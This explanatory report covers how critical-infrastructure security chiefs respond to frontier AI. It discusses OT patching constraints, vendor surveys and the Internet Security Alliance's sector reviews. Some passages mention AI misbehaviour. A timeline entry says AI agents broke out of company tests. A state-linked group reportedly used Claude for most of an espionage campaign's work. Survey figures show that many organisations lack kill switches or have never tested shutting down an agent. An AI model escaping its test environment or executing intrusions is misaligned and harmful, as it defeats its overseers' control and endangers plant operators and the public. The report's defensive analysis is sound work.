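# How chief information security officers in critical infrastructure are responding to frontier AI risks

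## Security chiefs, industrial systems and frontier AI models

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive accountable for protecting an organisation's computer systems. Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would harm public safety or the economy, such as electricity, fuel, water, health care and banking. At companies that provide these services, the CISO is often responsible for the machines that open valves, start compressors and switch circuits, as well as for office computers. In 2026 these executives also had to deal with frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Attackers use such models to find their way around unfamiliar networks, security teams use them to look for weaknesses before attackers find them, and operators and their suppliers are building AI into plant operations.

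### Who answers for the security of a plant

In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises senior managers to write a charter for protecting operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The charter should name the people responsible for that protection and give the most senior of them, such as the CISO, a mandate to run the programme.

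The CISO's authority has limits. In energy, natural resources and chemicals companies, according to the consultancy KPMG, CISOs usually do not sit on the board, so they need reporting lines to executives who can speak for them there. Other managers have also taken over parts of the traditional job. A chief security officer may handle physical security and fraud, the IT infrastructure team may handle network perimeters and logins, and a chief data officer may handle privacy. Regulators still examine the CISO's programme, and in some cases the CISO is personally liable.

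At National Gas, which runs Britain's high-pressure gas pipelines, the CISO, Polly Cameron, and the chief technology officer, Darren Curley, both report to the chief information officer (CIO), who sits on the executive board. The CIO gained that seat only recently, Curley said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Future-Proofing Critical Infrastructure*. Before that, the CIO reported to the chief financial officer, who was the only board member directly involved in security strategy. Curley chooses the technology and suppliers and oversees installation, and Cameron's staff run the security functions day to day. Curley acknowledged tension between the two jobs, mostly over which products to use. Their strategy covers three domains: the OT that opens valves and starts compressors, the critical national infrastructure systems that direct it, and ordinary office IT. National Gas sometimes runs duplicate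 security tools in each domain to keep the three separate.

Companies disagree about whether the CISO should be responsible for plant security. Fortinet's *2026 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 700 OT professionals. Sixty per cent placed ultimate responsibility for OT security with the CISO or the CIO, down from 69% in 2025, while the share who placed it with a vice-president or someone lower rose from 5% to 19%. Fortinet, which sells security products to these companies, takes this as a sign of maturity because it believes executives have reduced the risk enough to delegate it. The figures are equally consistent with top executives losing interest. In the 2026 survey, 81% said they planned to move OT security under the CISO within a year. In 2025, 80% said the same, but the share of companies where the CISO holds the responsibility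 then fell from 52% to 40%.

The case against putting the CISO in charge of industrial security is that the people at each site may know their systems better, and that the role began in IT and has little influence on the culture of operations. The SANS Institute, which trains industrial security staff, long answered the question of who should lead with "it depends", because its instructors had seen industrial security succeed and fail under CISOs, technology chiefs and heads of engineering. Whoever leads, NIST wants the team to include control engineers, control system operators, IT staff, security specialists and risk managers, and it recommends adding safety experts. Management and this team together approve any exception to the security policy.

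This sharing of power becomes awkward in a crisis. In *Mythos class AI and operational technology*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin suggests that boards decide in advance who may approve an emergency change, a production cut or a shutdown without waiting for a scheduled meeting. It adds that under Australian law, a company still has a duty to protect workers even when a supplier maintains the equipment.

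### Why plants cannot patch like offices

Information technology (IT) handles data, and operational technology (OT) handles physical processes. The part of OT that directly runs equipment such as a turbine, a valve or a substation is an industrial control system (ICS). According to NIST, information security programmes typically put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability, whereas in OT the order is safety, availability, integrity and confidentiality.

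The order reflects the consequences of a failure. Restarting an office server may lose a few minutes of work, but a restart in the middle of a continuous industrial process can stop production, damage equipment or hurt someone. Engineers therefore plan outages days or weeks ahead. Some protections that are routine in an office are dangerous in a control room. For example, a login screen that locks after several wrong passwords could keep an operator from the controls during an emergency. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

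Plant equipment also lasts longer than IT components, which last three to five years by NIST's estimate. OT commonly lasts 10 to 15 years and can exceed 20. Manufacturers build much of it for one use, often only one supplier can service it, and some service agreements forbid owners to add other companies' security software. Many older devices lack the memory to run such software anyway, and some have no encryption, error logs or passwords. The equipment in use may be getting newer. In Fortinet's survey, 40% of respondents said their control systems were under five years old, up from 20% in 2025, though such a large rise in one year is probably partly due to a change in who answered.

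When a supplier announces a serious flaw in a refinery's controllers, it tests the correction, and the refinery's engineers test it again because their plant runs custom applications that the supplier has never seen. The engineers then schedule an outage, install the update in stages, and in some cases have to revalidate the system. Because refinery units run continuously, this work may have to wait for a maintenance window, a planned stoppage in which staff can update or restart equipment safely. A substation may be far from the nearest crew, and the grid needs another path for the power while the equipment is off.

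Until the next outage, and permanently where the supplier has ended support, the operator relies on compensating controls, which lower the risk from a flaw without removing it. An example is a firewall that inspects traffic before it reaches the controller. Gilbert + Tobin describes the operator's task as a sorting exercise, deciding which assets to patch, which to isolate, which to shield, and when to cut production because continuing to run is more dangerous. Frontier models put pressure on this routine because they shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, while the wait for the next outage stays the same.

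### The layers of an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe a plant's network with the Purdue model, which divides it into layers and puts security controls between the office layers and the control layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in total, uses the model to sort industrial uses of AI.

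| Level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move valves and switches | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which run a single process or machine | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room software and operator screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
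| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, the databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes, analysis of exported plant data, threat detection |

The plan is useful because it segments the network, dividing it so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another. Someone who steals an office password starts at level 4 and has to get through several barriers before touching a controller. Real plants follow the diagram only loosely, because remote maintenance links, cloud services and forgotten connections cross the layers. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that the air gap many operators count on,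 a complete physical separation from outside networks, "hasn't existed in the vast majority of environments for a long time".

AI adds a new reason to cross the layers. CISA and its partners found small predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data exported from the plant. This keeps the less predictable language models away from the controls only as long as data flows one way, out of the plant.

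### Three routes to the operator

Frontier models reach an infrastructure company in an attacker's hands, in its defenders' hands, and inside its own systems and those of its suppliers.

Attackers have so far used AI mainly to speed up familiar techniques. In August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in sectors including energy and water, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). The controllers at risk could be reached from the public internet. Owners used to assume that nobody would find an obscure device. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a SANS Institute survey in which 39% of respondents had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed operational technology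 (OT) devices.

A city may depend on a system of which only a dozen exist in the world, and no security company would build a product for so few customers. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that AI agents make custom protection for such systems affordable. Suppliers can also use AI to test their own products. Dragos, which makes security software for industrial networks, has searched its platform for unknown flaws with Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability that its developer, Anthropic, gives only to approved defenders. The SANS respondents said they were limited mainly by a lack of AI expertise and doubts about the technology's reliability, and less by data.

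A CISO may notice the risk from the company's own use of AI last, because engineering or production teams often start it. In the SANS survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the working deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, and another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could. An AI company, a cloud host and an equipment maker may each supply part of a system without any of them documenting whether the whole can send commands to the plant. The survey figures cover AI of every kind, much of it presumably small predictive models in the lower Purdue layers. Frontier language models can also invent plausible falsehoods, and CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

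### Process knowledge as a brake on attacks

Cyberattacks with physical impact on infrastructure remain rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, an industrial security company, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. One explanation is that attackers lacked knowledge of industrial processes more than hacking skill. Vinayak Godse, chief executive of the Data Security Council of India, argues that the scarce resource was the process engineer who understood how a process behaves, how its safety systems respond and what a digital command does to a physical machine. That knowledge was spread among security, control and process specialists who rarely worked from the same material. A frontier model can take in engineering diagrams, supplier manuals, controller logic and historian data together, and so do part of the work that once needed a team.

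Two incidents from 2026 partly support the claim in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) that a lack of process knowledge holds attackers back. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants did no harm. A programming error made it stop itself, and the part meant to act on the plant was unfinished. A lack of process knowledge may explain the unfinished part but not the error, and models are already good at correcting code.

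A rival explanation for the small number of attacks is lack of motive. Harrington points out that criminal groups want money and that hurting people is bad for business, while states have to fear retaliation. If lack of motive has held these groups back, easier access to knowledge changes little for them. It changes more for activists and lone individuals who want to attack but have lacked the means. Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner worries about this group in particular, because AI can now take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources.

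An intruder who understands an industrial process still has to reach it. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an intruder's AI model recognised an industrial gateway on the office network and marked it as a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no prior interest in OT. The attempt to get through the gateway failed, and Dragos, which examined the case in *AI in the Breach*, found no evidence of a breach on the OT side. Dragos concluded that current models supply no new OT-specific capability but make OT more visible to intruders already inside the IT network. An attack on a Swedish thermal power plant in spring 2025 also failed, and the country's civil defence minister credited the plant's built-in protection, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026). Even an intruder who reaches a controller may still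 face a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when readings pass a set limit. NIST cautions that some modern versions communicate with the control system they are supposed to back up.

How reassuring this is depends on the operator. A large gas or power company with a well-segmented network keeps its office computers separate from its valves, and a model that can explain the valves does not remove that separation. A small water utility with a controller on the public internet has no such separation, so attackers' lack of knowledge may have been its main protection. Help Net Security reports that hackers whom US agencies believe to be linked to Iran have altered the readings on operators' screens at exposed American sites since at least March 2026, without needing a software flaw.

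### Main events of 2026

- January: an intruder using commercial AI models enters the office network of the Monterrey water utility.
- 7 April: Anthropic discloses Mythos Preview, a date recorded in *OT Security in the Age of AI Exploits*.
- July: AI agents break out of company tests.
- September: news appears of a test in which the security company Forescout turned AI on industrial controllers, covered in TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*.
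- Autumn: agent-driven attacks increase.
- December: the SANS Institute's survey on AI threats to industrial systems reaches the trade press.

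## What infrastructure security staff reported in surveys

Much of the evidence on how security staff in critical infrastructure regard AI comes from surveys that security companies pay for. The most relevant is *Cyber Security in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), from the British cyber security services firm Bridewell. Bridewell hired the market research company Censuswide to ask 600 people 26 questions in December 2025. The respondents had signed up to online panels to answer questionnaires, and they worked in 13 British sectors, including energy, water, rail, civil aviation, health care and central government. Bridewell says only that they were responsible for cyber security, so a CISO's answer may count the same as a network administrator's.

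IT Security Guru's *Cyber Attacks Hit 93% of UK Critical Infrastructure as AI Threats Accelerate* (2026) published the results on 19 March 2026, less than three weeks before Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, so the respondents answered without knowing of that model. They may have known of Anthropic's November 2025 report that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) recounts the episode.

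### How AI risk ranked

Bridewell asked respondents to pick up to five of their biggest cyber security challenges, and 39% chose "managing AI cyber risk", behind data protection and privacy (43%) and ahead of improving resilience (36%). Bridewell says this is the first time AI has entered the top five, but it had not offered AI as an answer in the previous three years. In an earlier Bridewell survey of 521 infrastructure security staff, 76% named attackers' use of AI as a current concern, according to SecurityInformed. The two figures don't show that concern fell, because the older one is only about attackers and the newer one counts only people who chose AI as one of their biggest challenges.

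Responses can be compared across sectors because everyone answered the same question. In transport, 55% of respondents chose AI risk, compared with 42% in finance and insurance, 41% in government, 37% in manufacturing, 35% in health care and 27% in utilities. Respondents in utilities chose data protection, resilience, regulation and cloud security more often than AI. Bridewell suggests that utilities are adopting AI more cautiously or controlling it more tightly.

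That explanation assumes that respondents were thinking of their own companies' AI. Bridewell did not define "AI cyber risk", which could equally mean attackers who use AI, or employees who paste confidential documents into a chatbot. The 27% may reflect prudence if utility staff were thinking of their own systems, but it looks more like complacency if they were thinking of attackers, because their sector is badly placed to resist quick exploitation of known flaws. ITPro's *Legacy kit behind vast majority of cyber attacks on utilities* reports from the same survey that 77% of utilities had suffered attacks involving outdated software or legacy equipment with no available patch. This was the sector's most common kind of incident, and long waits for maintenance windows make the problem hard to fix.

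### AI in defence

Bridewell also asked about agentic AI, which it defined as AI that can make decisions and act on its own. Thirty-six per cent said their organisation used it to automate incident response, 35% to hunt for intruders, 33% to adjust security settings and 31% to develop code, while 11% said they did not use AI. Bridewell adds the figures for incident response and security settings to report that 69% use AI for response. Respondents could choose several uses, so this total counts any organisation that does both twice, and the true share is between 36% and 69%.

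The survey responses don't separate software that disconnects an infected laptop from software that blocks traffic to a substation. Both would count as automated incident response, but the difference matters to a power or gas company because blocking substation traffic could itself cause an outage. Most of the reported use is probably in office systems. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* quotes Anthony Young, Bridewell's chief executive, as saying that OT security controls are five to ten years behind those in IT. Bridewell says AI should not make safety-critical decisions without human oversight.

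### Regulation as a motive

Regulation was the motive respondents named most often for maturing their security programmes, at 35%, up from 26% in 2025. Computer Weekly reported it as the main driver of security spending, but Bridewell asked respondents for up to three motives for improving security and did not ask what drove their spending. Two of the listed motives did concern money, namely the need to cut security costs (20%) and the need to show the board a return on investment (16%). Separately, 36% said an attack had led to a bigger budget.

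The comparison with 2025 is also imperfect because Bridewell used to ask where the greatest pressure to improve came from. Still, no other answer moved by more than four points, so part of the rise is probably real. The share who named evolving threats rose only from 24% to 25%. At the end of 2025, then, a new rule was more likely than news of a new kind of attack to prompt action in a British operator's security programme.

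Bridewell found that only 46% had "implemented" or were "fully compliant" with the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes for operators of essential services. Computer Weekly shortened this to "compliant", but a company can implement a framework and still fail parts of it, so the share that fully complies is presumably below 46%.

### Attacks, and how well the victims think they coped

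The figure that made the headlines, that 93% of organisations had an incident in the past year, is among the least informative. Bridewell calls these events attacks on one page and successful incidents on another. They range from ransomware to physical break-ins and include phishing, of which the average organisation reported 11 cases. The figures on consequences are more informative. Half reported an IT outage or disruption, 34% disruption to operations, and 31% lost revenue.

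Respondents who knew who had attacked them mostly blamed criminals (57%). Only 16% named a nation state, and 22% named an advanced persistent threat group, a category that often overlaps with states. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states. Both sets of figures can be right, because a company that loses money to a fraudulent email seldom needs the NCSC, and few companies have the information to recognise an attack by a foreign intelligence service. For the CISO of a gas network, the NCSC's caseload is probably the better guide to attacks that could interrupt supply.

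Respondents also rated their recovery from their worst attack, and 98% called themselves resilient, including those who chose "minimally resilient". The published breakdown adds up to only 60%, apparently because a digit is missing from one line. Sixty-three per cent felt highly or extremely prepared for the change to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, yet 38% knew of the government's guidance but had not read it.

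Outside observers find gaps that such self-assessments miss. Staff of the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, searched the networks of American energy companies during fiscal years 2024 and 2025. INL (2026) lists among its main observations that OT networks lacked buffer zones and that the use of outside contractors often left owners with a limited view of their own equipment. Martin Riley, Bridewell's chief technology officer, told journalists that any control engineer can explain how a safety system works, but not how many devices are connected to the network behind it. In Bridewell's survey, only 29% of respondents managed their connected devices through a central, continuously updated system. A company that does not know which devices it has can hardly judge how exposed it is to attackers who use AI to look for forgotten ones.

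### Kiteworks and the 22 energy respondents

Much more alarming numbers about energy come from Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling how sensitive data moves. Kiteworks manager Dario Perfettibile wrote in *How AI security gaps in energy create high-consequence risks* (2026) that 91% of energy organisations cannot isolate their AI systems from the wider network, 73% have no kill switch to stop a misbehaving system, and 64% have no technical limit on the tasks a system may perform. In May, Perfettibile added in *If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?* that only 9% run AI red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

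Neither article gives the number of energy organisations behind these percentages, but Kiteworks' brief on the energy sector, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, does. Of the 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders who answered in the last quarter of 2025, 22 worked in energy and utilities. The 9% is therefore two people, and the 14% of energy organisations with a written plan for AI incidents is three. Even in a random sample, two out of 22 would be compatible with a true share from about 3% to 28%, which includes the 24% Kiteworks found across all sectors.

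Perfettibile's 91% figure for missing network isolation is harder to trace. In the energy brief, 91% is the share that never run red-team exercises. The full forecast report puts the share without network isolation at 55% across all sectors and gives no separate figure for energy. Perfettibile may have attached the 91% to the wrong security control, or may have used an unpublished breakdown, since 91%, 73% and 64% match 20, 16 and 14 people out of 22. Either way, the figure does not support Perfettibile's next claim, that AI systems in critical infrastructure have "unrestricted network access". A demand-forecasting model can sit on a segmented office network, away from the industrial control systems, even if its owner has bought nothing specifically for isolating AI.

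Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), based on a survey in the second quarter of 2026, ranked energy and utilities first of ten industries on AI governance, with a score of 39 out of 100 against an average of 35. Six months earlier, Kiteworks had described the sector as dangerously behind on testing, monitoring and incident response. The two surveys counted different controls, and only 4% of the 459 respondents to the new one, about 18 people, came from energy. A CISO could cite Kiteworks to tell a board that the sector leads or that it trails, but either claim would rest on at most two dozen people.

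The survey has other problems. Kiteworks acknowledges that more respondents said they forward records of AI data access to a central monitoring system (33%) than said they produce such records (29%). Nearly half could not name their log management platform without asking a colleague, and only 5% were CISOs or vice-presidents of security. Of the roughly 290 organisations with AI in production, 23% had never tested whether they could shut down an AI agent. This result deserves more weight than any of the energy figures because it comes from a larger group.

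### Joint security for IT and OT

For *The Mind of the CISO*, the security software company Trellix had the research agency Vanson Bourne survey 500 CISOs and holders of equivalent posts in October 2025. All worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and fewer than 90 worked in energy, oil, gas and utilities.

Of the 500 CISOs surveyed, 96% agreed that bringing IT and OT security together is essential for protecting critical infrastructure. In its press release, Trellix (2025) contrasted this with the "yet only 40%" who planned to invest in it over the next 12 months. The gap is weak evidence that CISOs are failing to fund what they endorse, because the two figures come from different kinds of question. Agreeing with a statement requires no commitment, and these CISOs agreed with almost everything: 97% thought a mix of cloud and on-site computing more resilient, and 94% found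 balancing compliance, security and innovation among the hardest parts of the job. The 40% comes from a question about investment priorities, put to the 445 who run such mixed systems. It was the second most popular choice, three points behind cybersecurity in general, which might include some of the work of joining IT and OT security. Also, 38% of all respondents said their organisations had already fully merged the two functions, so they may have had less left to buy.

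In the same survey, 41 per cent of the CISOs said their leaders had limited awareness of how OT security differs from IT security, which is better evidence of an obstacle. Executives who do not know why a controller cannot be restarted during normal operations are unlikely to fund alternatives to restarting it.

Answers about AI in the Trellix survey also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Eighty-nine per cent of CISOs agreed that attacks run by autonomous AI are a major new risk to their organisation. When the same CISOs ranked emerging threats, 39% put such attacks in their top three, one point ahead of more sophisticated phishing and three points ahead of targeted attacks on OT and critical infrastructure.

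### Whether opinion moved after April

Trellix and Bridewell finished their fieldwork months before the Mythos announcement, and only the later Kiteworks survey came after it. Each company asked about AI differently.

| Survey | When people answered | Respondents | Question | Leading AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trellix | October 2025 | 500 CISOs or equivalents, all sectors | Top three emerging threats | Autonomous AI attacks, 39% |
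| Kiteworks | Last quarter of 2025 | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders | Top security concerns | AI vendors' handling of data, 30% |
| Bridewell | December 2025 | 600 security staff in British infrastructure | Up to five biggest challenges | Managing AI cyber risk, 39% |
| Kiteworks | Second quarter of 2026 | 459 security, IT and compliance staff | Single greatest risk in the next year | Ungoverned AI reaching sensitive data, 18% |

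The 18% isn't comparable with the earlier 39% and 30%, because respondents to the last survey could choose only one risk. Ungoverned AI came first, ahead of insiders (15%) and sophisticated outside attackers (14%). So even after April, these respondents worried more about what their own AI systems could access than about better-equipped intruders. That may be true of this group, which was mostly non-industrial and included many IT and compliance managers, but there is little reason to assume it of people who run power stations. The SANS Institute's industrial survey, which the trade press had covered by December, is more relevant to them, but the reported results cover what respondents had seen and installed and include no ranking to compare with Bridewell's. It is therefore still unclear whether AI has moved up the list of risks for energy CISOs since Mythos.

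Sponsors influence these surveys mainly by choosing the questions. Kiteworks asked about "AI data gateways", a control close to its own business, found energy 17 points behind on them, and recommended buying them. Bridewell's report quotes Riley as saying that a company without AI in its security operations centre cannot claim to be doing everything it can. Sponsorship does not make the answers false, and comparisons between sectors within one survey are still fairly reliable, but a survey from a sponsor with nothing to sell would help. By May 2026 the NCSC was running its own survey on frontier AI to inform its guidance, according to ICAEW, the English and Welsh chartered accountants' body.

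## The five-sector assessment by security chiefs at the Internet Security Alliance

In 2026 the Internet Security Alliance (ISA) had a few senior security figures from five sectors (defence, financial services, health care, energy and information technology) explain at length what AI was changing in their companies. Bridewell, Trellix and Kiteworks had instead asked hundreds of people to choose among prepared answers. ISA is a US trade association that works on policy advocacy and security guidance for company boards, according to *Larry Clinton*, the World Economic Forum's profile of ISA's president.

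Each sector review answered the same four questions, which Clinton set out in the first of several posts on the study:

1. What gaps in cybersecurity policy does AI create for privately owned critical infrastructure?
2. Which policies would close them effectively, at a cost that industry and government can sustain?
3. Which further policies does each sector need?
4. How can industry and government best assure good governance of cybersecurity in the AI era?

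The presenters spoke at ISA's board meeting in July. ISA then revised the drafts into papers, ran the sector reports through AI tools to find what they had in common, and scheduled a briefing for congressional staff on 2 September.

ISA already had a policy model. It published its first cybersecurity "social contract" in 2008, and the Obama administration's Cyberspace Policy Review cited it a year later, according to the Internet Security Alliance's *Social Contract*. The model's premises are that private companies own most American critical infrastructure and that market forces alone will not make them protect it as well as the country needs, because some attackers have the resources of a state and much of the benefit of one company's security goes to others. Industry therefore commits to demonstrating good security practice. In return, government offers incentives, legal certainty and shared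 tools, and relies less on detailed mandates.

### The threats GE Vernova put first

Mike Woods, vice-president for cybersecurity and chief of staff to the CISO at GE Vernova, presented the energy case. The company makes gas turbines, wind turbines, nuclear plants and grid equipment, and buys from tens of thousands of suppliers. *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026), the Internet Security Alliance's account of the presentation, lists three leading threats.

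One threat is fraud that uses AI-written emails and text messages tailored to utility executives and finance teams, or cloned voices that ask for a wire transfer. Another is states using frontier models to find flaws in industrial software and grid management systems faster than companies can deal with them. The third is ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. AI could speed up these attacks, and criminals could aim them at operational technology (OT). Woods raised the possibility of malware that spreads by itself through substations, connected field equipment and digital twins (software replicas of physical equipment).

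AI-assisted fraud is the least dangerous of the three threats and has the strongest evidence. Woods linked it to the attacks on the casino company MGM and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, but fraudulent transfers cause financial losses and don't stop equipment such as turbines. Woods gave no example of a state using AI to find flaws. The paper names Mythos as the kind of model states would use, although Anthropic restricts access to it. Self-spreading malware in substations would do the most harm, but it is still a forecast.

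### AI from the drawing board to the field

Woods followed AI through the life of an industrial product and named controls for each stage.

| Stage | Use of AI | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers write software and firmware with AI assistants | Model validation during development, adversarial testing, lists of the software and AI components in each product |
| Manufacturing | Robots and imaging systems inspect wind-turbine blades, and models predict maintenance needs | Rules for training data, separation from industrial control systems, human authority over production decisions, monitoring for model drift |
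| Supply chain | Suppliers use AI in their own work and products | AI clauses in contracts, disclosure of AI use, assessments of suppliers, validation of components before installation |
| Operations and field service | AI informs grid management and the dispatch of crews | Audit trails, thresholds at which a person must decide, response plans for AI failures |

Mistakes made at the design stage last the longest because plant equipment stays in use for decades. A mistake that an engineer accepts from an AI assistant today could still be present in a substation in the 2040s. A list of components lets a utility find out which of its machines contain the faulty part, though it does not prevent such mistakes.

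For manufacturing, Woods wants shop-floor AI kept separate from industrial control systems, but also told the board that developers are building AI components for those same systems. Separation cannot protect a controller from a model inside it, and Woods did not resolve this difficulty. The remaining safeguards for such products are human authority over decisions and monitoring for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from a model's training data.

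A utility's CISO could use the supply-chain controls soonest, because they work through purchasing. Customers have begun asking GE Vernova how its use of AI could affect the products they buy, and GE Vernova asks its own suppliers the same. Woods also pointed to the digital service platforms on which a manufacturer gathers operating data from many customers. A weakness in such a platform would expose all of them at once, and no single customer could fix it.

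Woods argued that the cybersecurity team cannot be solely responsible for AI risk because the controls also involve engineering, purchasing and contract law. That complicates the plans of many companies in Fortinet's survey to move OT security under the CISO, since other departments would still be responsible for much of what Woods listed.

### Shutting down a site to contain one machine

Woods's most specific complaint to the board was that staff have only "blunt objects" for dealing with an intruder inside an OT network. They can shut the site down and then clean it up, but they have no "scalpels" for isolating one compromised component while the rest keeps running.

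A controller is much harder to isolate than an office laptop. Security software routinely cuts an infected laptop off from the network, and its owner loses an afternoon's work. If staff disconnect a controller, it may keep carrying out the intruder's instructions, and the control room can no longer see or correct it. If they switch it off, the process it runs stops. Some older devices also cannot run the security software that would carry out an order to isolate them. Segmentation lets staff close the link between two parts of a network, but it does little to stop an intruder from moving among machines within the same part.

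Woods cited the attack on Ukraine's power grid that forced a return to manual operation in winter, years before the present war, as proof that attackers understand this weakness. The example also points to an option between shutdown and precise isolation, in which crews who can still work the equipment by hand can keep some power flowing while others clean the computers. Woods did not discuss how many operators still have such crews.

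The gap predates frontier models, but faster attacks make it more damaging. If ransomware takes days to spread, engineers have time to work out which machines it has reached. If it takes minutes, the safe choice is to stop everything early, so a false alarm causes the same outage as a real attack. Woods wants industry to develop, test and measure more precise containment, and companies to report on their containment capability. ISA's paper gives no cost or timetable and does not identify who would build the tools. GE Vernova makes grid equipment, so it would presumably sell some of them.

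### More flaws than anyone can fix

GE Vernova has tested its own environment with several advanced models to find weaknesses before an attacker does. According to ISA's paper, Woods concluded that companies may have to concentrate on limiting damage because they cannot fix every flaw immediately. The paper does not name the models, give the number of flaws or report whether the tests touched production equipment.

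Mastercard has the same problem, according to the Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in Financial Services* (2026), which is based on a presentation by Jon Brickey, a senior vice-president at Mastercard. A human reviews every flaw that the company's tests with frontier models uncover. Brickey said that if this remains the method, "we lose the race", and that the industry will eventually have to trust automated responses. He plans to begin with human review of every important decision, then automate one class of action at a time as evidence accumulates that the machine handles it reliably.

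JR Williamson, CISO of the defence contractor Leidos, explained why sorting flaws by severity, so that teams fix serious ones first and leave minor ones for later, no longer works well. Frontier models can now chain several minor flaws into one serious attack, so a low score no longer means that a flaw can wait. Power and gas companies depend on this sorting more than most, because they can patch only during maintenance windows and must choose what to leave. Williamson suggested that companies may be moving towards a rule of "patch first, think later" for exposed systems, with a way to undo patches that fail. That rule can work in an office, but in a plant a failed patch on a controller may stop production before anyone can reverse it, so Woods's emphasis on limiting damage suits operators better.

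### Eight ranked risks in defence

The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) is based on Williamson's presentation and is the only one of the ISA papers to rank a full list of risks. It ranks them by likelihood and impact combined but gives no scores.

| Rank | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI agents that use tools, and the connections that let them | Critical |
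| 2 | Unreliable output, and people who trust it too readily | Critical |
| 3 | Leaks of data, including classified information | Critical |
| 4 | Adversaries' progress with AI | High |
| 5 | Manipulated inputs and poisoned training data | High |
| 6 | Dependence on suppliers and other third parties | High |
| 7 | Theft of models and intellectual property | High |
| 8 | Regulation, export controls and legal liability | Moderate |

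The three critical risks all arise from a contractor's own use of AI, and adversaries' use of AI ranks fourth. Woods's three leading threats, by contrast, were all attackers' actions. Williamson says defence companies have worked with AI for more than forty years. They now put generative models into mission systems that engineers designed around predictable automation. A model connected to tools can act on its wrong answers. Classification rules also do not fit the new systems, because the sentences employees type into a chatbot lack the labels that documents can carry, and a model can combine unclassified facts into a picture that ought to be secret.

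The first two risks also apply to a power company. The SANS Institute's survey found that some industrial AI can already send commands to control systems. An operator who accepts a confident but wrong recommendation could also damage equipment, even without an attacker.

Williamson deliberately put regulation last, because the urgent problems are operational and no current policy addresses them. Leidos still wants federal action, including an executive order setting up a national framework for AI security risk, and assurance standards for cleared contractors, phased in through the annual defence authorisation act. Williamson also wants rules for automated defence. Nobody has settled what a defensive AI may do on its own, or who is liable if it causes harm. Clinton says this leaves operators at legal risk whether they act or wait. For example, if a grid company's software disconnects a substation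 to stop an attack that turns out to be harmless, it is unclear who would be liable for the blackout.

### Where the sectors agreed and where energy differs

In August, Clinton published eight points of agreement that AI tools had found by comparing the sector reports. Four concern companies' own AI. Every sector adopts AI faster than it can govern it. Agents need different governance from older models, because agents act with their own credentials while older models gave answers for a person to act on. Most of the risk comes from what surrounds a model, such as its permissions, tools and data connections, and companies already know how to manage access. Annual assessments cannot keep up with systems that change between reviews.

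The security chiefs also say that attackers now move faster than human reviewers and mostly rely on fraud at scale, impersonation, poisoned data and weak suppliers. On policy, they say that smaller organisations cannot carry the burden alone. All five sectors hold boards accountable and prefer incentives scaled to risk over uniform mandates.

Clinton concludes that the five sectors agree on the diagnosis but differ in the consequences of a failure. A failure in energy threatens physical safety and continuity of service, while one in finance threatens confidence in the system. A failure in defence threatens national security, and one in health care threatens patients' safety and access to care. The other four sectors often rely on IT companies as a shared supplier.

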